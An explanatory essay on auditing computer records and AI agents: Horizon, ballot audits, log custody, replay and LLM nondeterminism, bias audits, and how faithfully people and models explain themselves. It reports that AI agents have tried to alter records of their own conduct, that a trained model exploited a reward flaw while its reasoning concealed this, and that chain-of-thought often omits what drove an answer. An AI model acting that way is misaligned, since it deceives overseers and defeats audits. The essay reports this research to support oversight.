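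Parliament quashed convictions in bulk, without separate appeals, through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024. By then many defendants had lost their savings, businesses or homes. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the public inquiry found at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of their experiences. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to the first volume of the inquiry's report, gives a total of more than £1.2 billion in redress for 9,100 people.

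#### What reform could change

The government attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, because even section 69 was a modest safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly. A Fujitsu employee could probably have given similar assurances about Horizon.

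The presumption still mattered because it determined which side had to investigate the system's reliability first. A prosecutor who has to show that a system is reliable must ask its supplier about known faults, and the defence can then test the answers. Because prosecutors had no such duty, a subpostmaster had to suspect a particular fault before she could ask for the documents that might reveal it.

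As of the summer of 2026, the presumption remained in force. In March, Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to replace it with a rule that courts admit disputed computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it is reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated a preference for changing the rules of court instead. In the same debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot read from the minister's letter on practice abroad. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries continued to function.

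The committee that writes the criminal courts' rules took a narrower approach. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The worry is reasonable, since nearly every prosecution now includes text messages, phone records or other computer output. Members approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. These would encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting hearsay evidence, so they would not abolish the presumption. The committee's next rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the part on hearsay.

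Neither approach gives defendants access to the system itself. In the March debate, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person accused because of a glitch could make her case without that access. A company that uses an AI agent could provide the equivalent by letting a customer or employee see the relevant log, the known faults of the tools that wrote it, and a list of everyone who could change it.

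Investigations into the scandal also continue. The inquiry's final report could not appear before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, and the police are waiting for it before they recommend charges. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that a government review of about 100 separate prosecutions for benefit fraud was still unfinished in July.

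### Software independence and paper ballots

Subpostmasters had no separate, universally accepted record to check Horizon's figures against. Designers of voting systems have worked on the same problem, because a losing candidate has good reason to distrust the machine that counted the votes. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed software independence as a standard in *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems*. A voting system meets this standard if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the result.

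The software may still contain faults, but people must be able to detect a wrong result without trusting the software. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this requirement because any recount uses the same data. Officials can check a scanner's count of hand-marked paper ballots by counting the paper themselves, so the scanner meets the requirement.

A ballot printed by a machine is weaker evidence of a voter's choice than one marked by hand. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues (2020) had people vote on machines that misprinted one of their choices. Only 6.6% of those who weren't prompted to check the printout told a poll worker that something was wrong. A voter who marks a ballot by hand can still make a mistake, but software can't change her choice before it reaches the paper.

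Officials rarely need to count every paper ballot. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest acceptable chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

Suppose the scanners report that candidate A beat candidate B by 60% to 40%, and the risk limit is 5%. One common method starts with a score of 1. Each ballot for A multiplies the score by 1.2 (the reported share of 0.6 divided by the 0.5 that A would have in a tie), and each ballot for B multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4 divided by 0.5). The audit can stop once the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit.

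If the first 100 ballots split 60 to 40, the score is

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

which isn't enough. If the split is 90 to 60 after 150 ballots, the score is

1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

and the officials can stop. If the election had really been a tie, ballots for A and B would be equally likely, and the average multiplier would be (1.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1. The score would have no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. If B had really won, the chance would be smaller still.

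The number of ballots needed depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. With a reported result of 52% to 48%, the same method would need about 3,700 ballots, whether 100,000 people had voted or ten million.

Office work usually has no equivalent of a hand-marked ballot, but some records come close. The support desk can compare a sample of the refunds in its agent's log with its bank statement, and ask the customers whether the money arrived. Software also keeps the bank's record, so this does not strictly meet Rivest and Wack's standard, but a fault in the agent's tools is unlikely to produce a matching error at the bank. The address change is harder to check because the log and the database may both contain the same misreading of the customer's message, and only the customer can confirm the correct address.

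### Who holds the record

An audit of paper ballots is reliable only if the ballots have been guarded. If someone can add or remove ballots, the audit will confirm whatever result the altered set supports. Digital logs need the same protection, and the party that holds them may be the one they could incriminate.

The outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025, depended partly on whether the record could be trusted. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S was travelling through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. The driver reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

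According to evidence at the trial, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find them. An expert for the plaintiffs later examined the car's computer and recovered traces of the upload. Tesla then found the data on its servers. The company said it had handled the matter clumsily but denied hiding anything.

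The jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. The jury was deciding on the car's design and warnings, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone concealed the data on purpose. The motive matters little to the question of who holds the record. A hash chain would not have helped the plaintiffs, because they had no log to check. They succeeded because a trace of the upload survived on a device that Tesla did not control.

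Many companies that use AI agents are in a similar position to the plaintiffs, because the agent's supplier stores the logs on its own servers. A contract can give the customer a right to the logs, but sending a copy to the customer's own storage as each action happens is safer, since it doesn't depend on the supplier's cooperation after an accident. The customer also needs to prevent the agent from accessing that copy, because researchers have observed AI agents trying to alter records of their own conduct.

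### Bookkeepers, witnesses and duplicate paper

Human institutions faced the problem of custody long before computers, and mostly solved it by giving the record to more than one person. The medieval English Exchequer recorded payments as notches on a wooden tally stick. Officials split the stick lengthwise and gave one half to each party, so an extra notch cut in one half would not match the other. A duplicate receipt book works the same way. Like the hash held by the outside auditor, the customer's copy reveals later changes to the record, but it also shows the original amount.

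Businesses also limit what any one employee can do alone by having one person handle the money and another keep the books, a form of separation of duties. A cashier who steals $360 then has to persuade the bookkeeper to falsify the ledger. This fails if the two cooperate, or if the bookkeeper copies the cashier's figures without checking the cash. Horizon lacked even this separation, because the Post Office relied on its own system's accounts, investigated the shortfalls and brought many of the prosecutions itself.

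Witnesses can provide evidence that an entry was true when it was written, which neither a duplicate nor a hash can do. For example, two people who watch a colleague count the cash can report that the money was there. They may misremember or lie, but a lawyer can question them separately and compare their answers. Witnesses are also expensive, so offices reserve them for occasions such as opening a safe or signing a will. Software can send a copy of every entry to an outsider at almost no cost, so it is much better than people at protecting ordinary records from later changes, but someone still has to count the cash to find out whether the entries are true.

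## Replay: running the same case again

Replay means running a recorded case again from the same starting state and inputs. It can expose some of the false entries that pass every integrity check. In Dalmellington, for example, engineers with a recording of the subpostmaster's key presses could have fed them into a copy of Horizon to see whether one delivery became four entries. Replay works well for conventional software if someone has prepared for it, but it is harder with AI agents, where the word often refers to something weaker.

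### Deterministic replay

A conventional program gives the same result whenever it has the same code, starting state and inputs, but some of the inputs are easy to overlook. Suppose the support desk's script grants refunds up to 30 days after delivery, and up to a total of $500 a day. Its result depends on the customer's form, but also on the clock, the payment system's reply and any random number it uses to create a reference. It can also depend on the timing of threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. If the day's refunds stand at $450 and requests for $40 and $50 arrive together, the script will grant whichever it handles first and refuse the other.

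Deterministic replay requires recording all of this. Before the run, the recording software saves the starting state, including the version of the program. During the run, it stores every value from outside the program and the order in which the threads acted. An engineer can later restore the saved state and restart the program, while the replay software supplies the recorded time, random number and network reply whenever the program needs them. The script then grants the same refund as before, even if the 30 days have since passed.

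*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of AI agents, gives four conditions for a replay guarantee. The task, code and configuration must stay fixed. The program must behave deterministically between recorded events. The recording must include every outside input and scheduling decision that affects the program's state. The replay software must check that each recorded result belongs to the same request at the same point in the run. One unrecorded input can break the guarantee, and *Proof of Execution* (2026) excludes such inputs from its own replay coverage. It also notes that a successful replay is consistent with the recorded conditions, which may no longer hold in the outside world.

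### Event sourcing

Some systems store their data in a form that makes part of this automatic. An ordinary customer database keeps the current address and may overwrite the old one. Under event sourcing, the database stores the sequence of changes, and the software calculates the current state from it. The support desk's account for the customer who moved might look like this:

| Event | Address after the event | Net amount paid |
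|---|---|---|
| 1. Account opened at 12 Mill Lane | 12 Mill Lane | $0 |
| 2. Order 5512 paid, $40 | 12 Mill Lane | $40 |
| 3. Address changed to 8 Park Road | 8 Park Road | $40 |
| 4. Refund of $40 | 8 Park Road | $0 |

If the parcel left between events 2 and 3, an auditor can find the address the desk held at the time by applying only the first two events. When the software reaches event 4 while rebuilding the account, it must only recalculate the balance. Calling the payment system again would send the customer another $40.

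Event sourcing reproduces the state of the account but not the decision behind it, because rebuilding the account doesn't run the refund rule again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) extends the method to AI agents by storing the model's responses and the tools' results as events. The software labels each model response with a hash of the entire request, including the instructions, the messages and the model's name. When a replay reaches a request with the same hash, the software uses the stored response instead of calling the model, so the replay is repeatable even though the model might respond differently if called again. In strict mode, the software also compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference.

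### Why a model's answers vary

A language model usually picks among the likely tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model takes the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

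The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output depends on that choice.

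The order of addition depends on other people's requests. Servers process requests in batches and divide up the arithmetic differently for batches of different sizes, so the same question can get a different answer when the server is busier. Thinking Machines Lab found that the model's calculations repeat exactly if the whole batch is the same, and so rejected the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. But *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that one model gave varying answers to a prompt processed alone, on an Nvidia H100 chip with its default settings. In one case a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two candidates.

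Most of these variations probably affect only wording, but some affect what an agent does. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a model to write a tool call, and found that a change in batching altered the call in two of them. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. An auditor who reruns a disputed refund and gets a different amount therefore can't conclude that someone has altered the log.

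### The cost of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that additions happen in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software and 55 seconds on the first repeatable version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the ordinary software. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of about 34%.

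SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running models on a company's own servers, both support repeatable answers in 2026. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta and says the operator has to switch it on. It works on many recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have checked it on a list of open-weight models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, also off by default. Requests can also include a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, to make answers repeatable above temperature zero.

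These modes can be slow. On servers with several chips, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as the normal setting, and vLLM's 2.83 to 10.3 times. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the slower calculations can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. The tests used different models and workloads from those of 2025, so they don't show that the slowdown has grown. It may soon shrink a good deal, since Xin and colleagues' own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. Qi and colleagues instead protect only selected requests, which would suit a support desk that needs only its refund decisions to be repeatable.

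All these guarantees apply only to a fixed set-up, because a new chip or software version can change the rounding. To repeat a refund decision from two years ago, the desk would need the old model on an equivalent server. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't arrange this, because the provider controls the servers and may update or withdraw the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, does not guarantee exact replay for hosted models and treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

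Even a repeatable model would give a different answer if its tools returned different data. An agent that reran the support case today would find the new address already in the database and might conclude there was nothing to correct.

### Three meanings of replay

Developers use the word "replay" for three operations, which are used to answer different questions. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) offer all three for an agent that investigates database faults, and call them narrate, mock and live.

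| Operation | What runs | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back a recorded run | No part of the agent | What did the agent read and do, according to the log? |
| Re-running with recorded tool results | The model, the surrounding code, or both | Would a different model, instruction or program have acted differently on the same information? |
| Re-running live | The model, code and tools | What would the agent do with this case today? |

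Product labels don't reliably show which kind of replay a product offers. The "exact" mode in *NovaFabric*, for example, only reports whether the recording includes a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call, and doesn't run the agent.

Reading back a run is safe and takes few resources, and it lets a company try a new rule on old cases. Waghmare and Sufi did this with their approval policy. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the recorded attacks, and the policy would have required approval before each of those actions. A person might still have approved some of them, so the policy would not necessarily have prevented all 29 attacks. Waghmare and Sufi also kept counting the agent's later actions after each request for approval, although a refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

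Re-running a case with recorded results can test a repair. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built six test incidents, including one in which an agent uses the order number as the refund amount, so that order 5512 at the support desk would produce a refund of $5,512. Their software reuses the model's recorded request and runs only the later steps, including the repaired refund tool, so a developer can check whether a new cap blocks the payment. In all six incidents, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A simpler test that also reused the tool's recorded result could not check the repair, because it never ran the code for the new cap. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used a simulated model, so the study demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how many real faults it would catch.

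This kind of replay becomes difficult when the agent departs from the recorded path. If a new model looks up an order that the old one ignored, the recording contains no response to that call. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, therefore says that an experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. Stopping with an error is the safest rule, though the replay then can't show where the new path would have led.

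Anyone who reruns an agent also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian ran agents several times on invented financial cases. On a task about faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that refers a problem to a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed that difference.

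The 84% may be too high, because the test software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output. The logs also listed the temperature as zero, although the request hadn't set one, so an auditor who trusted them would have misjudged how random the agent was.

A few matching runs are weak evidence of consistency. Suppose an agent refunds $40 nine times in ten and $50 otherwise. The chance that three independent runs all agree is

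0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

so most auditors who tried it three times would see no variation. With eight runs the chance falls to about 0.43.

### Repeated effects after a restart

Agent software often saves checkpoints, copies of the agent's progress that let it continue after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. If the agent refunds $40, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the refund, it has no record of the refund and may issue it again.

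Payment systems usually guard against duplicate payments with a unique reference for each request. If the same reference arrives twice, the system doesn't pay again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that this works only if the caller sends the same reference both times. A conventional program can be written to do so, but a language model may make up a new one. They tested an agent with a simulated bank that checked for duplicates. A second payment went through in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't.

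These duplicates are hard to find in an audit because each payment has its own reference and looks legitimate. They also make fraud possible, since a dishonest payee who runs a service the agent uses could crash it on purpose after being paid. Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent reuse a single-use approval. In two attempts, Zheng and colleagues got a server to accept an approval the agent had already used. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every such attempt.

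The frameworks that run language models can also cause problems. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five agent frameworks with ordinary, predictable code in place of a model. According to its documentation, CrewAI, one of the five, resumes without repeating completed work, but it ran a completed step again after a crash. Its own total looked correct because it had rebuilt its saved state from the beginning, and only a separate count of outside actions revealed the duplicate. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice. Another framework, LangGraph, avoided repeating completed work after a pause for human approval but repeated it after a crash. When two processes resumed the same approval at once, the approved action happened twice in all ten trials. Khan tested versions from mid-2026, and other versions may behave differently.

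The remedy is to keep a record of completed effects that survives the restart. Zheng and colleagues propose a design called ACRFence, in which software between the agent and its tools records every irreversible action. After a restart, a small language model compares each new request with that record. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the earlier result without paying again. If the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence and acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. For a task as regular as a refund, the desk could avoid relying on a model's judgment by having ordinary code build the reference from the ticket and order numbers, so that it would be the same after a restart and the payment system could recognise the repeat.

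### Re-performance, reconstruction and re-interview

Auditors can also run a case again through re-performance, which means independently repeating a check or calculation that staff originally did. An auditor might take 25 old refunds, apply the desk's written policy to each order and compare the amounts. If the script contains the wrong refund rule, an exact replay will repeat the error, while an auditor working from the written policy should get a different answer. Re-performance works whether a clerk, a script or an agent handled the case, but it is slow, and where the policy leaves room for judgment, the auditor's answer isn't necessarily better than the original.

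A manager can also reconstruct the case by showing the original message and records to another clerk to find out what someone in that position could have known. But the second clerk may have different habits and experience, so this is more like testing a different AI model than replaying the case with the same one.

Re-interviewing the original clerk avoids that problem, but she remembers the first occasion. She may choose $40 again to seem consistent, or $30 because she has since learned that $40 was wrong. However, her memory may fill gaps in the record.

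An agent restored to its starting state, including any lasting memory, doesn't remember the first run. As long as the model is still available, the company can give it the same message and the same recorded data a hundred times and count how often it chooses $40. A manager can't do this with a clerk, who would remember the case. The count can show whether the original choice was typical or a fluke, but not why the agent made it. The company can also change one detail, such as the customer's name, to test for bias.

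## Controlled tests and stated reasons

A log of actions records what an agent read and did, but not which part of the material influenced its decision. An auditor can look for that influence by running controlled experiments, such as changing a customer's name while leaving the rest of her message alone, or by asking whoever made the decision to explain it. Software has a large advantage over people in these experiments, but it is much less clear that it gives better explanations.

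### Algorithms as discrimination detectors

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) apply this advantage to discrimination law in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*. They accept that algorithms as organisations use them today can increase the risk of discrimination, but argue that algorithms can also make discrimination easier to detect, because whoever builds one has to specify far more than an employer who tells a manager to pick good candidates.

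Suppose a company wants a program to rank job applicants. Someone has to choose the objective, which is the outcome to predict, such as first-year sales or a supervisor's rating, as well as the inputs and the past cases used as training data. A training program uses these to produce the screening program that scores applicants. Discrimination can enter through any of these choices. If supervisors have underrated women, for example, a program that predicts their ratings will underrate women too. But an auditor can inspect the ratings, train a second version on sales figures instead, and compare the two rankings. The auditor can also enter the same applicant twice with one detail changed.

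A hiring manager decides how much weight to give each qualification without writing it down. She may give experience a lot of weight for one applicant and very little for the next, and may not know it. If a rejected applicant sues, she can usually give a respectable reason for that one decision, and the court has little to test it against.

The one-detail test needs more care with an AI agent because the agent's answers can vary between runs. Suppose a support desk runs one complaint 100 times under each of two names, and the agent grants the refund 90 times under the first name and 80 times under the second. If the name made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in 20. If the agent instead granted 900 and 800 refunds in 1,000 runs under each name, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Either result would cover only one complaint, so the desk would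 need to repeat the test on a range of complaints.

### The résumé study and the health-care algorithm

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies of racial bias he co-wrote, one on employers and one on an algorithm.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively White or African American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 10.08% of the time and those with African American names 6.70%, so a White name brought 50% more callbacks. The random assignment means the names caused the gap. A name can suggest social class as well as race, but the study found little evidence that class explained the result.

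The work took months of faxing, and each employer usually received only four résumés. In 82.5% of cases nobody got a callback. Nearly 9% of employers favoured the White applicants and about 3.7% favoured the African American ones. An employer who called one White applicant and nobody else might have had an innocent reason, so the study showed discrimination on average but did not identify which employers were responsible. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, partly overcame this problem by sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies, which was enough to single out some of them.

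The other study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined an algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. It used the algorithm's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

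This happened because the developers wanted to find the sickest patients but had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of their care. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones, so a fairly accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. To measure the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

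Mullainathan likens the analysis to asking the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times what it would do with a patient. The comparison is a little misleading because the algorithm didn't use race as an input. Changing only a patient's recorded race would have left the score unchanged, so an auditor who relied on that test would have found no bias. The team found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health.

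*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general criticism of discrimination research. Studies usually estimate the effect of race itself, which misses unfair gaps in decisions that are formally race-blind. The paper proposes measuring whether similarly qualified people from different groups get different results, whether a human or a machine decides. A support agent that never reacts to names could still unfairly refuse more refunds in some postcodes, and only a comparison of equally deserving customers would reveal this. That comparison requires independent evidence of who deserved a refund, which a support desk may not have.

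#### Repairing the bias

The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which cut one measure of bias by more than 80%. That measure was the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients at the same score, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. The test was run on data, so it didn't measure how many patients later received better care.

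Nothing similar was possible for the employers. Mullainathan points out that training against implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best, whereas a company can update software. He is right that the algorithm was easier to repair, and a corrected version can also reach every hospital that installs it. But he is comparing one algorithm, whose manufacturer was willing to help, with hundreds of employers who did not know they were in a study. The algorithm would have been harder to fix if its manufacturer had profited from the bias. Organizations can also improve human decisions without changing anybody's mind. Some orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen, and an employer can remove names from résumés before managers read them.

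### Access, stored data and law

The health-care study was easy only because Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and data on what later happened to the patients. They note that companies usually keep such algorithms secret, and that outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. The résumé study was difficult, but the researchers didn't need anyone's permission to run it.

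Mullainathan is therefore optimistic only if there is "proper regulation", which he said in 2019 did not exist. Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, much as financial firms already keep records for regulators. A well-funded agency with trained auditors would examine that data. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise expect algorithms to help against discrimination only if the law changes to allow this kind of inspection.

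In a British case on police facial recognition, a program that anyone could test in principle was about as hard to examine in practice as a hiring manager. South Wales Police scanned faces in public places and immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not trigger an alert. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* describes how the Court of Appeal accepted the deletion as a privacy safeguard but observed that, without those data, nobody could assess whether the software had a built-in bias. The supplier withheld other information as commercially confidential. The court held that the police had not done enough to satisfy themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The article adds that it may be commercially unrealistic for a public body to demand the data in its contract.

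These conditions are even harder to meet for AI agents. A company that rents a language model can't inspect the training data, and the model's training objective has no simple connection with refunds. The company can still vary the inputs, and a regulator could do so from outside by sending invented complaints, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés. But the system tested must be the one that customers get. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran more cleanly when their software detected an official emissions test.

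### Seeing inside a model and understanding it

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that an AI is a "white box" and a human brain is a black box. They reason that a developer can read and change every number inside an AI model, while a parent or employer can influence a person only from outside, through rewards, punishments and example. They add that researchers can run many experiments on a model and reset its memory after each one, which makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and prevents the model from adapting as a human volunteer might.

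Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that anyone who trains a language model can view all of its billions of weights, the numbers that determine its output, but argues that this access doesn't readily explain the output. If a model reliably answers "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in low air pressure, its designers could probably work out why fairly quickly. He would like both sides to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box".

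Much of this disagreement disappears once the auditor's question is clear. Researchers could discover that the health-care algorithm underrated Black patients without tracing its arithmetic. An experiment can also show whether a refund would have been larger under another name, even if nobody understands how the model works. Pope and Belrose's argument is mostly about changing a model's behaviour, which doesn't require a full explanation either. Understanding matters more in untested situations, where the auditor has to predict what the model will do. An experimenter can try a thousand complaints and still miss the unusual wording that makes the agent refund everyone.

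Byrnes also argues that the ability to reset an AI depends on how it learns. The language models he was discussing do not change their weights while they work. If a future system learned continuously, as a brain does, even reading a newspaper would change it slightly, and earlier experiments on it would be open to question. Researchers could partly address this by saving copies at several stages and testing each one, but they would be testing past versions rather than the current one. Agents with lasting memory already have a milder form of this problem. A support agent with six months of notes about customers may treat a complaint differently from a fresh copy.

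### How people explain their choices

Asking the clerk why she chose $40 would be much quicker than running experiments. Her answer is useful if it identifies what influenced her, but psychologists have good evidence that such answers are often wrong.

The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 people compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but the share of people choosing each one rose steadily from 12% for the leftmost to 40% for the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot directly observe what caused a choice and instead give a cause that seems plausible, which is why outsiders who only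 hear about a situation tend to suggest the same reasons as the people who were in it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks dispute this reading in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). If people examined the stockings from left to right and kept preferring the latest pair, then a judgment about quality was the immediate cause of the choice, and position only affected which pair they judged best. Someone who answered "the quality" would have reported that judgment correctly. This is a fair point about the stockings, but choice blindness is harder to explain this way.

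Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated choice blindness in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, and in the other cases they explained a choice they had not made. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although only the woman in the substituted photograph wore any.

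The effect occurs with moral views as well as faces. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire that reversed the meaning of some moral statements after people had rated them. In the study, 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

Office workers often have more to base their explanations on than the people in these experiments did. A clerk who applies a written refund policy can point to the clause she used, and her manager can check that it covers the case. The experiments are more worrying for decisions that depend on judgment, such as whether a customer sounded honest, because the clerk could give a sincere and sensible explanation that has little to do with what swayed her.

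### How models explain their answers

Recent language models usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can also ask for an explanation afterwards.

A model's explanation of its own output can be wrong, much as a person's explanation of their own decision can be. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. The study also shows that researchers can sometimes explain a simple output without decades of work.

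Reasoning that a model writes before answering could be more reliable than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

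In another part of the study, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An auditor who read only the reasoning would usually have found a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

Tests without planted hints give much lower failure rates. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and supported each answer with a plausible argument. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Paired questions and planted hints each test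 for only one kind of misleading reasoning, so the same model can do badly in one study and almost perfectly in another, and neither result is a general rate of honesty.

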